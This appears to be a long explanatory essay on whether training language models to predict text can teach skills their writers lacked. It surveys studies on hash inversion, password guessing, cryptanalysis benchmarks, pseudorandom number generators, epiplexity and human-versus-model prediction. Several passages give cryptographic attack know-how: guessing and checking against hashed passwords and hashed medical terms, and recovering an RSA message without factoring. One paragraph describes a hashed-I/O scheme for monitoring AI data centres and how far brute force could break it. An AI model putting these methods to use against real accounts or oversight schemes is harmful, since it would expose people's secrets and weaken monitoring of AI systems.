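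Some encodings are much easier for a model to learn than a hash. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, turns each group of three characters into four, independently of the rest. "hello" becomes aGVsbG8= and "Hello" becomes SGVsbG8=, which differ only in the first character. A model can therefore learn Base64 piece by piece. The MD5 hashes of the same two words are unrelated, so a model can't learn MD5 this way.

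A chain of thought removes the limit on sequential steps, because the model runs again for every token and can read what it has already written. The difficulty then becomes accuracy. If a model writes four intermediate values of eight characters at each of 64 steps, it has to produce 2,048 characters without an error, since an early mistake scrambles everything after it. It would get the whole series right only about 13 per cent of the time at 99.9 per cent accuracy per character, and about 81 per cent of the time at 99.99 per cent.

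Models have had trouble with far simpler operations on such strings. *StringLLM* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on questions about hash strings, such as the position of the first "dc" in a given hash. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 48.9 per cent correctly with a plain prompt, 52.0 per cent when it worked step by step, and 68.0 per cent when it wrote a program. People working by hand got 95.7 per cent. One cause is that tokens often contain several characters, so the model does not receive the string character by character. Newer models may do much better, and the study did not test whether models could compute a hash. But a model that makes mistakes when locating characters in a 32-character string is unlikely to carry out all the steps of MD5 correctly.

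A correct answer on an input that has never appeared online would show that a model had overcome these problems. That would be a real skill, but every computer can already do this, and it isn't enough to recover a plaintext.

### Guessing and checking

Passwords are usually vulnerable to guessing, even when the hash function has no known weakness. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a method for sharing notes on a copyrighted novel without sharing its text. The method replaces each word of the novel with a hash, so that only readers who own a copy can match the notes to the words. If these were ordinary SHA-256 hashes, an attacker could hash every word in the language beforehand and then look up each hash from the novel. Shortening the hashes until several words share each one prevents this, because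 the attacker can then narrow down the possibilities but not identify the word.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quantifies the same problem. It proposes that an inspector monitor a data centre by seeing hashes of its messages instead of the messages. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the inspector could identify any one-token message by looking up its hash in a table of 200,000 entries. One specialised chip could compute about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to try every three-token sequence and about a third of all four-token sequences. Meaningful text is easier to guess, so the chip could find any sensible message of fewer than seven tokens.

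At that speed, about 200 trillion hashes a second, hashing all the eight-character strings in the storage example would take less than a fiftieth of a second. The random 16-character password described earlier would take more than seven million years to crack. Both cases use the same hash function and differ only in the number of possible inputs.

*Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes hiding sensitive medical terms by hashing them, and describes recovering a short, hard-to-guess term from its MD5 hash as computationally challenging. That is true only if an attacker has no list that contains the term. Anyone with a medical dictionary can hash every term in it in seconds and look for a match.

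A language model working alone is badly suited to this kind of search. If it wrote 2,048 characters of working for each password, checking the rockyou list would take about 29 billion characters. A laptop can check the same list in under a minute. A model might still help by suggesting which passwords to try first, while ordinary software checks them.

Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this division of labour in *When Intelligence Fails*. They generated 20,000 fictitious user profiles with names, birth dates, hobbies and other details, and asked three models for ten likely passwords per person. TinyLlama guessed correctly for 1.34 per cent of the profiles, Falcon-RW-1B for 0.64 per cent and Flan-T5-Small for 0.57 per cent. None of the guesses matched a SHA-256 hash.

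The models never saw a hash, so the zero is not a finding about hashes. Software hashed their guesses and compared the results with the hash of the real password. The plaintext comparison ignored capital letters and punctuation, so "anna1990" would count as a correct guess for "Anna-1990". The same guess would fail the SHA-256 comparison because the two strings have unrelated hashes. That difference probably explains why a few guesses matched in plaintext but none matched by hash.

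Conventional methods did far better than the models. Rehman and colleagues credit a rule-based method, which combines personal details according to common habits, with 33.07 per cent within ten guesses, but a table in the same paper gives 21.9 per cent for that method and 31.1 per cent for the best conventional one. The comparison is weak evidence about language models in general, because the largest of the three models tested had 1.1 billion parameters, all three were already old, and none had extra training on leaked passwords. Rehman and colleagues describe an earlier neural network that learned from more than 100 million leaked passwords and outperformed rule-based and statistical methods. The test passwords were also synthetic, which may have favoured methods that follow fixed rules.

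### Breaking a weak scheme

Cryptographers have considered MD5 broken for years because an attacker can construct two inputs with the same hash, called a collision. Collisions are a serious problem for digital signatures, but they do not help someone who has only a hash and wants the password behind it.

Benchmarks in cryptography can give a similar false impression, because many of them test whether models can recover hidden messages. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encrypted 501 texts with nine methods and asked seven models to decipher them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recovered 98 per cent of the texts without error when they were in the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, in this case three. It scored 96 per cent on Morse code and zero on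 AES and RSA, two modern encryption systems.

The two zeros have different explanations. Nobody can break the AES texts, which used a random 128-bit key. The RSA texts used a toy key based on 3,233 (53 times 61), so the strength of RSA does not explain the failure. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models decipher only texts encrypted with methods that are common in their training data. A shift of three is the best-known version of the Caesar cipher, so even a score of 98 per cent on it does not show that the model could handle any shift.

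Newer models do better, especially when they can run code. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, gave 17 models multiple-choice questions, proofs and 150 challenges from hacking competitions. OpenAI's o3 missed only three of the 135 multiple-choice questions. Overall, the best model scored 234.8 out of 300 and human experts scored 267.0. Much of that gap came from the competition challenges. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have narrowed the gap.

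These challenges reward finding a mistake in how someone used a cipher. In one of them, a program encrypts the same message twice with RSA, raising it once to the power of 71 and once to the power of 101, and each time keeps only the remainder after division by the same large number. Since 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, the solver can recover the message without factoring the large number, by raising the first result to the power of 37 and dividing by the second result raised to the power of 26. Spotting this takes mathematical skill, but it doesn't weaken properly used RSA. A model could solve every such challenge and still have no way to invert a sound hash function.

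### Telling recall from computation

Anyone with a laptop can use a new random string to test whether a model is recalling a hash or computing it. The tester generates 16 random characters, computes their MD5 hash, and asks the model for the hash of the same string. The pair has never been online, so the model cannot recall it, and the chance of guessing the hash is 1 in 2¹²⁸. A correct answer would therefore mean that the model had computed it. Repeating the test with and without a chain of thought would show whether the model could do so in a single forward pass. Asking for the string given only the hash should fail every time, and a success would be a significant result in cryptography.

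A gentler test is to change one letter of the password. A model that has memorised the hash of "hello" may fail to hash "hellp", while a model that computes hashes will do equally well on both. Another test, in the reverse direction, is to change the last character of the hash of "hello" and ask for the password. The first eight characters of a hash are almost always enough to single out one password among 14.3 million, so a model might recognise a hash from its beginning and ignore the rest. Such a model would still answer "hello", which would now be wrong.

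A salt is a random string that a website adds to each password before hashing it. Even the most common password then has a new hash, which a model won't have memorised and a search engine won't find. Someone who knows the salt can still hash likely passwords with it until one matches, but has to start again for every new salt. A system that names a common password from its salted hash must therefore have guessed and checked passwords rather than recalled the answer.

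The last test is to change one of the constants in MD5, give the model the full rules, and ask for the hash of "hello". A model that follows the rules will produce a new string, while one that relies on memory may give the familiar hash starting with 5d41. The hard questions in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues are similar to this test, but would need to include the rules. A shift of 11 would serve the same purpose for the Caesar cipher.

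Passing the recall part of these tests would not support Yudkowsky's argument. His example assumes a pair that the model has not seen, and a person with a notebook could match a model that has memorised the pair. Failing on fresh strings would not refute him, because his argument is about the task, not about what any model can do. But recall does reduce the pressure on a model to learn anything harder, because it can memorise the pairs that are common enough to affect the loss noticeably, and those too rare to memorise hardly affect it.

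## Which hidden rules a model can learn from examples

Some rules shape a great deal of text without anyone writing them down. A program that prints random-looking numbers might fill thousands of pages without the formula behind them appearing on any page. A model could predict new numbers by working out the formula, though not by memorising the pages, and it would then have learned something its text never stated. This is relevant to version (c) of the ceiling claim, which holds that a model cannot acquire an ability no writer showed. Models can learn some hidden rules from examples, but others are as hard to work out as a strong hash is to crack.

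### Rules that no fast program can find

Cryptographers call a function f one-way if it is fast to compute but hard to reverse. A computer can calculate f(x) in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the length of x. But any equally fast method that is given f(x), for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the length. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

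Given a one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Equivalently, no fast program can read part of the string and guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. A language model is a fast program that predicts what comes next, so this limit applies to it.

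Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every seed, and its log loss over the whole string would be about 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that a fast predictor's loss stays close to a million bits. That loss is the entropy H(p), which is only 128 bits, plus the divergence D(p‖q), which no model that runs in a reasonable time can reduce by much.

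### Rules that give no partial credit

A neural network can also fail to learn a rule that other methods find easily. Pretraining adjusts the model in small steps that follow the gradient, a calculation of how a tiny change in each of the model's numbers would affect the loss. This method, gradient descent, works when a nearly right rule scores better than a wrong one.

Parity is the simplest rule that does not meet this condition. Someone picks a secret set of positions in 30-bit strings and labels each string by whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions. Suppose the secret positions are 3, 8 and 21, and a learner has found only 3 and 8. Its answers are right only when bit 21 is 0, which is half the time, so it does no better than guessing.

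*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows how little the gradient depends on the secret. For strings of d bits there are 2^d possible secrets, and the variance of the gradient from one secret to another is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its numbers. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is about 1/33,000 of G. Random differences between examples would hide it unless each training step averaged over roughly a billion examples. The bound holds for every network architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not solve the problem. In the paper's experiment, a network large enough to represent any parity did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

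Yet a computer can find the secret almost instantly from a few more than 30 examples. Each example is an equation with 30 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, solves the equations together, but gradient descent only adds up what each example contributes separately.

The theorem concerns a secret picked at random, and leaves open whether a network could learn one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a standard network with one hidden layer fails in this case too. A small network of this kind can compute the answer exactly, but one trained with a noisy version of gradient descent learns practically nothing unless the number of training steps grows exponentially with the number of positions. These results apply to ordinary training.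 According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), gradient descent can learn parities quickly if it uses small batches of examples and starts from a carefully constructed network. Shoshani and Shamir call such networks contrived because the networks in effect run a general-purpose computer that carries out Gaussian elimination.

Parity is much easier to learn when the examples show the intermediate steps. If each example also gives the running answer after bit 3, after bit 8 and after bit 21, every line depends only on the previous line and one new bit, and the model is scored on each line separately. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that training on answers alone fails and training with intermediate steps succeeds. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends this with a staged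 training method, after which the model answers without writing out the steps. For a secret set of k positions, the method uses log₂ k layers and log₂ k stages, or six of each for 64 positions.

The step-by-step solutions a model learns from need not all follow the same style. In experiments for *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned parity from different kinds of step-by-step solutions. Human text often includes working in many styles, as in textbooks and forum answers. A list of hashes and passwords includes no working, so a model trained on it has to find the whole method at once.

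### Predicting a simple random-number generator

Ordinary software gets its random numbers from generators that are much weaker than the cryptographic kind. One of the simplest, the linear congruential generator, computes each number from the one before:

x_{t+1} = (a·x_t + c) mod m.

It multiplies the current number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by the modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, the sequence runs

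1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. It looks disordered, but odd and even numbers alternate. The remainders after division by 4 go 1, 0, 3, 2 over and over, and the remainders after division by 8 repeat every eight numbers. A learner that has noticed only the alternation can already rule out half the candidates for the next number, which lowers its loss by 1 bit. The four-number pattern saves another bit. Unlike parity, this rule gives partial credit.

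Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained small transformers on sequences of this kind. The models saw the numbers but not the formula. In the easier task, every sequence had the same modulus, but the test sequences used values of a and c that did not occur in training. A model had to work out how each new sequence behaved from its earlier numbers, rather than recall it from training. For a modulus of 2,048, a model with one layer and one attention head (the component that fetches information from earlier tokens) was enough to do this.

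Accuracy rose in steps, at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers and so on. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's internals and found that it had sorted the numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 4 and higher powers of two. To predict the next number, the model looked back a number of positions equal to the largest power of two that the sequence so far allowed. It copied the last binary digits, which repeat at that distance, and used other earlier numbers to work out the remaining digits. When the researchers blocked everything except the strongest of these backward links, the model could still copy the last digits but could no longer predict the others.

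The generator has a, c and the current number, so it only has to multiply, add and divide. The model did not have a or c, so it had to find a different method, which no text in its training data described.

Two-layer models reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen values of a and c for moduli up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The count of earlier numbers they needed as input grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many. The harder task also used moduli absent from training. This task required at least three layers, the largest test modulus was 2¹⁶, and success meant only 60 per cent accuracy. One attention head tracked the largest number so far, which served as an estimate of the modulus.

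These models learned to copy before they learned the rule. Some training sequences repeated within the context window, so the model could predict them by copying. Accuracy on the longer sequences rose only later, when the model also began to succeed with unseen moduli. A model trained only on the short, repetitive sequences never learned to handle new ones. When a model can get a low loss by copying, training does little to push it towards the rule, much as when it can memorise common hashes.

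### Scrambled generators and the square-root rule

NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, generates random numbers with a permuted congruential generator. The generator updates a hidden number, the state, with the linear formula above and outputs only a scrambled part of it. In one small version with a 16-bit state, the program compares the upper eight bits with the lower eight, writes 1 where they differ and 0 elsewhere, and then rotates the result by an amount that depends on the top three bits of the state. An observer sees numbers from 0 to 255 and has to infer which of 65,536 states produced them.

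Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models on several such generators, again testing them on unseen values of a and c. Models trained on only one generator with a 16-bit state were almost always right after seeing 128 numbers. A single model trained on all the generators was right more than 90 per cent of the time after 512 numbers. In a further test without the scrambling, a model saw only the top bit of each 16-bit number and still predicted the next one correctly 95 per cent of the time by the 256th number.

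For one type of scrambled generator, a model had to see about 0.5√m numbers, where m is the modulus, before its accuracy passed 90 per cent. The largest models tested had 52 million parameters.

| Modulus | Half its square root | How training started | Accuracy late in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 128 | From scratch | Close to 100% at the 128th number |
| 2¹⁸ | 256 | From scratch, with some 2¹⁶ sequences mixed in | 99.1% at the 512th |
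| 2²⁰ | 512 | From the 2¹⁸ model | 97.0% at the 640th |
| 2²² | 1,024 | From the 2²⁰ model | 92.6% at the 1,279th |
| 2¹²⁸ | 2⁶³, about 9 × 10¹⁸ | Nobody has tried | Unknown |

The last row gives the size NumPy uses by default. At a billion numbers a second, the generator would take almost 300 years to produce as many numbers as the rule requires, and the model would have to read them all before its predictions became reliable. This estimate is an extrapolation from measurements that cover only eight doublings of the modulus, from 2¹⁴ to 2²². The last row is 106 doublings beyond that range. A different method might also need far fewer numbers.

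Better methods exist. The researchers estimate that about five outputs contain enough information to determine a, c and the starting state, though a brute-force search would have to try every combination. Cryptographers have also published an attack on the 128-bit generator that recovers its state from 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires the modulus and the multiplier a in advance. Tao and Barkeshli present their models as going beyond it because the models aren't given either value. But each model trains on more than a million sequences that share one modulus and one kind of scrambling, and the attack works on a far larger generator than any the models have handled.

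The comparison with brute force also depends on whether it includes the computation used for training. By the paper's formulas, trying every combination for a modulus of 2²² takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per sequence. A trained model needs less than a millionth of that to read a sequence and predict its continuation, but training it takes about 10¹⁹ operations. Brute force therefore takes less computation overall unless there are more than about a hundred sequences to crack.

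Training began to fail as the modulus grew. At 2²⁰, a model trained from scratch was stuck at 4 per cent accuracy after 75,000 steps. Guessing would score about 0.1 per cent, so the model had learned something, but it showed no sign of finding the rule. A model that started with what another had learned at 2¹⁸ did not get stuck. Mixing in examples with a smaller modulus, at first just 1 per cent of the sequences, helped further. The bit patterns that models learn at one modulus recur at larger ones, so learning the smaller problem makes the larger one easier. A longer training run might have succeeded without this help, as one did at 2¹⁸.

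The order and variety of the examples therefore matter as much as the rule. The researchers built a series of easier problems leading up to the hard one. Web text used for pretraining contains such a series only by chance, as when a subject has both primers and research papers.

A proof that a transformer can run a generator does not show that training will find the right settings. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, Li and Zeng (2025) constructed by hand a one-layer transformer that computes a linear congruential generator and a 17-layer one that uses a chain of thought to compute the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. They also trained models on Mersenne Twister output and reported almost perfect accuracy, but only on the training data, where memorising would produce the same score.

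None of these generators is cryptographically secure, and Tao and Barkeshli leave secure ones to future work. A model that learned to predict a secure generator's output would have broken the generator's security.

### Epiplexity, a measure of what there is to learn

In the generator experiments, models found methods that their data never described. Finzi and colleagues offer a general account of when this happens. They reply to the argument from a perfect learner that it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An observer with limited power often can't run the process that made the data, or can't run it backwards, and may have to learn something else to predict well.

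Their measure, epiplexity, comes from asking for the shortest description of a dataset. The description has two parts, a program P that assigns probabilities to the data and the data encoded with those probabilities. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its expected log loss on the data X. The length of P* is the epiplexity, and its remaining loss is called the time-bounded entropy. A page that repeats "01" has little of either, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A page of random passwords has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program can do much better than guessing. Epiplexity is high when a long program predicts the data much better than any short one.

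Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method, which they describe as a heuristic, adds up how far the loss on each new token is above the final loss. If a model's losses on four tokens were 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and its final loss was 3, the estimate would be 2 + 1 + 0 + 0, or 3 bits. Their more rigorous method is 2 to 10 times slower and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

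Cellular automata provide a clean test of which rules a model can learn. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of them for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained models to predict the last row from the first. With Rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. With Rule 30, they made no progress. With Rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training. The programs for the three rules are almost identical, but only Rule 54 produced data with high epiplexity.

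### Hidden bits and missing probabilities

A model can learn Rule 30 over fewer steps, so the researchers used it to build a small version of the hash problem. They took a random row of 32 cells, applied the rule four times, and deleted h of the original cells. The model saw the remaining cells and had to predict the final row. A program can easily produce this data by applying the rule and erasing some cells, but the model has to work out what the program erased to predict the result.

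The models' loss fell to h bits, which is the lowest possible value because the h erased bits are random. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying all 2^h possible values of the erased bits, running each through the rule, and dropping those that conflict with the final row as its cells appear. The unlimited predictor in the password example does the same with its million candidates. The program that generates the data never performs this search. Finzi and colleagues infer the strategy from the loss and the growth in computation, not from the models' internals.

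The puzzle is much easier to learn than MD5. Information in a cellular automaton moves at most one cell per step, so after four steps each cell depends on at most nine of the original cells. A model can get partial credit by predicting some cells correctly before it can predict the others, which is impossible with MD5. When the researchers applied Rule 30 eight times and asked for the original row given the final one, the models never reached the lowest possible loss, although they did when predicting the final row from the original.

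In a second experiment, the missing information was easier to recover. A program wrote sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, using a table that gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The model received the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. Where the table was complete, the model could read off the probabilities. For the missing entries, it had to count how often each symbol had followed another in the sequence so far. If A had followed C six times and D had followed it twice, A was the better guess after the next C.

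The program that wrote the sequences has the full table, so it never counts. Yet the models' final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that both reads the table and counts. The models learned to read the table before they learned to count. Epiplexity was highest when the table was partly complete, because the model then needed both skills.

This is direct evidence against the idea that a model can learn only what its source used. It is weaker evidence against version (c), because counting how often one thing follows another is an ordinary human skill. The experiment shows that a model can develop a skill because prediction requires it, even when the data contains no example of anyone using that skill.

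### Patterns that the rule does not mention

A model may also learn more than its source used because it has too little computing power to imitate the source. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, a few simple rules produce shapes such as gliders, which travel across the grid and interact when they collide. A computer with enough time can predict the grid by applying the rules repeatedly. An observer without that time can still predict a good deal by learning how gliders move, even though gliders are not part of the rules.

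Finzi and colleagues tested this idea with Rule 54, which produces similar moving patterns. One kind of model had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, direct prediction did better, and epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a certain point, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had found the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly. The researchers think the direct models had learned a growing collection of patterns and collisions, but they inferred this from the loss and the epiplexity and didn't identify a glider inside a model.

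In a less artificial test, models trained on chess records had a higher loss when each game's final position came before its moves than when it came after them, but epiplexity, which measures how much a model learns, was also higher. Models trained on the harder order later did equally well on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Data that is harder to predict can therefore teach a model more, as long as the difficulty comes from structure and not from noise. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity doesn't measure whether what a model learns is useful for a given task.

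Less has been proved than the experiments suggest. Assuming that one-way functions exist, the researchers prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is a very slow rate. They think there is probably no general limit on how much a model may have to learn beyond the program that made its data, but they have not proved this.

### Clues scattered over many documents

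In the generator experiments, the model had all the evidence about a sequence in front of it when it made its prediction. In pretraining, evidence is often spread over many documents that the model never sees together. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could still combine it. The researchers further trained an existing model on statements of the distance between a city with a made-up name and various known cities. No statement identified the city, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

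In another test, each training example gave one input to an unnamed function and the resulting output. Some models could then define the function and even compute its inverse. Success was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated rules. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a model's own behaviour. After training on examples of risky financial choices that never used words such as "risk", models described themselves as inclined to take risks.

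These tests used real language models, so they are more relevant to the ceiling claim than tests on number sequences, but their hidden rules were simpler. The models already knew about Paris, arithmetic and risk from pretraining and only had to work out which familiar idea fitted the scattered clues. Scientists often have to do the same, but finding an idea that nobody has had is harder.

### From small models to large ones

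Size helped models learn the scrambled generators. At a modulus of 2¹⁶, larger models were as accurate after 128 numbers as smaller ones were after 256. A large language model has over a thousand times as many parameters as the models in those experiments, but size does not help with a rule like parity, where the gradient carries almost no information about the answer.

Training data matters at least as much. For the modulus of 2²², Tao and Barkeshli generated about 4.2 million sequences, or 5.4 billion tokens, all from one type of generator and in the same format. That would be only about one part in 5,600 of a 30-trillion-token training set, but few hidden rules are likely to have so many clean examples on the web. Mixing also makes the rules harder to learn. The model that learned several generators at once needed more training and longer sequences than the specialised ones, and a language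 model learns from text on every subject.

The way numbers are written and split into tokens also affects which rules a model can learn. Tao, Doshi and colleagues found that moduli that were powers of two were easier when the tokens represented base-256 digits, and powers of three were easier in base 243. Web pages usually print numbers in decimal, and a language model may receive several digits as one token. Both can hide a pattern that is obvious in binary.

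Natural text has a lot of structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues compared equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, and estimated that the text had the highest epiplexity (learnable structure) and the images the lowest. The images contained the most information overall, but over 99 per cent of it was unpredictable detail. The estimate for text does not separate structure the writers knew about from structure nobody had noticed, and only the second kind would count against version (c).

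Anyone could test a language model without access to code by giving it a few hundred numbers from a linear congruential generator with fresh values of a and c and asking for the next one. But a success would be hard to interpret, because textbooks explain how these generators work and how to break them, and the model might be applying a method it had read about. A better test would use a made-up generator with no published attack and include many of its sequences, without explanation, in the pretraining data.

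## Predicting what the writers did not know

In the forum comment that introduced the hash list, Yudkowsky also suggested training a model only on scientific papers up to 2010, each with its date and title at the top, and then asking it to continue from a 2020 date and title. To do this well, the model would have to work out a decade of discoveries that were not in its training text.

A paper's results section poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers who report that a drug lowered blood pressure have run the trial, so they can write "lowered" without being able to predict it. A model that has read only the title and the methods has to predict the word from what it knows about medicine. Unlike with the hash list, partial knowledge helps, because even a rough idea of how such drugs work beats a blind guess. People can also attempt this task, so researchers can compare models with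 experts.

### Facts that earlier text does not settle

One user objected that scientific papers report facts about the world that earlier papers don't fully determine. If a 2020 paper describes a species of bacteria that nobody had seen in 2010, no amount of intelligence can derive its traits from first principles. Another user answered with the example of Charles Darwin, who saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly inferred that a moth with an unusually long tongue must exist to feed from it. By the end, the participants nearly agreed that much of science consists of surprises, but that a model still has a lower loss if it works out the rest.

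Suppose 80 per cent of similar drugs lowered blood pressure, the others raised it, and the earlier text contains nothing else of use. A model that gives each outcome a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on the word. A model that has learned the pattern averages 0.72 bits, and no predictor can do better, because those 0.72 bits are part of the entropy H(p). Now suppose the methods section includes the drug's chemical structure, and anyone who understood the chemistry well enough could work out the outcome from it. Then the entropy is zero, and a model can keep reducing its loss towards zero by learning the chemistry, even if no living chemist understands it that well.

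Anyone with a hash and a list of possible passwords can check that the answer is fixed in advance, but nobody knows how much of the answer is fixed when the evidence is papers and news. Weather is an exception because its forecasting limit is known. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, and that the equivalent limit for other events is unknown.

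Another objection was that pretraining mixes documents from all years, so a model can learn about a 2008 experiment from a 2009 review and use that knowledge to predict the 2008 paper. It therefore gets little practice at predicting from the past alone. One user thought that even an extremely intelligent model trained this way would probably fail to predict papers from 2020. Also, any paper dated 2020 in a collection that ends in 2010 must be fiction or a misprint, so the model might reasonably continue the title with science fiction. These are doubts about what ordinary training produces, and they don't refute the claim about the loss.

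### People and models at the same task

In a widely cited comparison of next-token prediction, humans had a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had a perplexity of 20.5. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits, so a predictor with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so people seemed to be well ahead.

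*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the perplexity figure for humans to a study in which people rated sentences from 0 to 3 for how human they seemed, and did not predict any text. The study got the figure by fitting a curve to the ratings of some weak models and extending it far beyond the data.

In the paper's first experiment, 60 people worked through passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed one token at a time. After each guess, a website showed them the correct token before they guessed the next. Across 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29 per cent. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours,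 and all of them scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and members of a Facebook group. They had not studied how the software splits text into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the models' lead narrowed considerably. The researchers couldn't say why, because this filter also removes many rare names, and models estimate how often those occur far better than people do. Memorised web pages are unlikely to explain the models' lead, because GPT-Neo-1.3B scored 54.5 per cent on passages from its training set and 54.7 per cent on passages kept out of it.

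A person's log loss is harder to measure. Nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens, and asking only about the right one would give the answer away. In the second experiment, each player therefore read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next token: the true one and one from GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. The player then said how likely one was compared with the other.

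Enough of these ratios determine the probability. Someone who thinks "mat" is twice as likely as "sofa", twice as likely as "floor", and the only other possibility, must give "mat" one half, because the ratios to "mat" are 1, ½ and ½ and add up to 2. In general,

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)],

where h(y) is the person's probability for the true token y and the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a small sample of likely tokens, using 1,640 comparisons by 54 people.

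The players did worse than GPT-2-small on this measure too, but the result is weaker than the first. It assumes everyone has the same probabilities in mind. Players could choose only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Overconfidence also raises the loss. Someone who says 99 per cent and is right nine times in ten averages a loss of 0.68 bits, while someone equally knowledgeable who says 90 per cent averages 0.47. Shlegeris and colleagues think such poor calibration explains part of the high human perplexity.

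GPT-2 predicted people's text better than people did, even though it wrote less coherently than they do. This is possible because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor needs good probabilities for all of them. The models also kept improving after they had passed the human players, so the training task must reward some skill beyond a human reader's. On text kept out of training, accuracy rose from 48 per cent with 125 million parameters to 55 per cent with 1.3 billion and 58 per cent with 6 billion.

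The models' advantage may come mostly from knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that language models can store more general knowledge than people, which may explain the result. A reader with an encyclopedia and unlimited time might close some of the gap. The paper also cautions that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

### Guessing who wrote a text

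Style is another source of clues. One forum user, replying to Yudkowsky, expected language models to develop a far broader sense of the types of writers than any person has, because no person has read as many of them.

On a forum where every post ends with its author's name, writing the name takes no skill, but predicting it from the post requires recognising the author's style. With 1,000 equally active members, a model that guesses blindly has a loss of about 10 bits on the name. Narrowing the author down to 100 people by spelling and punctuation reduces the loss by 3.3 bits, and recognising the individual removes all 10. The same clues help in the middle of a post. A writer who has used "colour" and "whilst" is more likely to call a car's fuel "petrol" than "gas".

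Few readers could tell which of a thousand strangers wrote a paragraph, though people who study writing style statistically attempt this with a computer's help. Identifying the writer is a second skill, after hash cracking, that helps a model predict text but isn't needed to write it. A model can learn this skill gradually, because each trait it infers lowers the loss a little. The next-token experiments don't show how much of the models' lead came from this skill.

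### Telling a real finding from an altered one

BrainBench, a neuroscience test, is closer to the results-section example. Each question gives two versions of a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Both have the same background and method, but one has the real finding and the other an altered one. Human experts choose the version they think is real and say how confident they are.

Testers measure a model's perplexity on both versions, without asking it a question, and count the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reproduces an example in which the perplexity is 1.459 for the original and 2.173 for the altered version, or about 0.54 and 1.12 bits per token. The model's choice is correct because the original has the lower perplexity.

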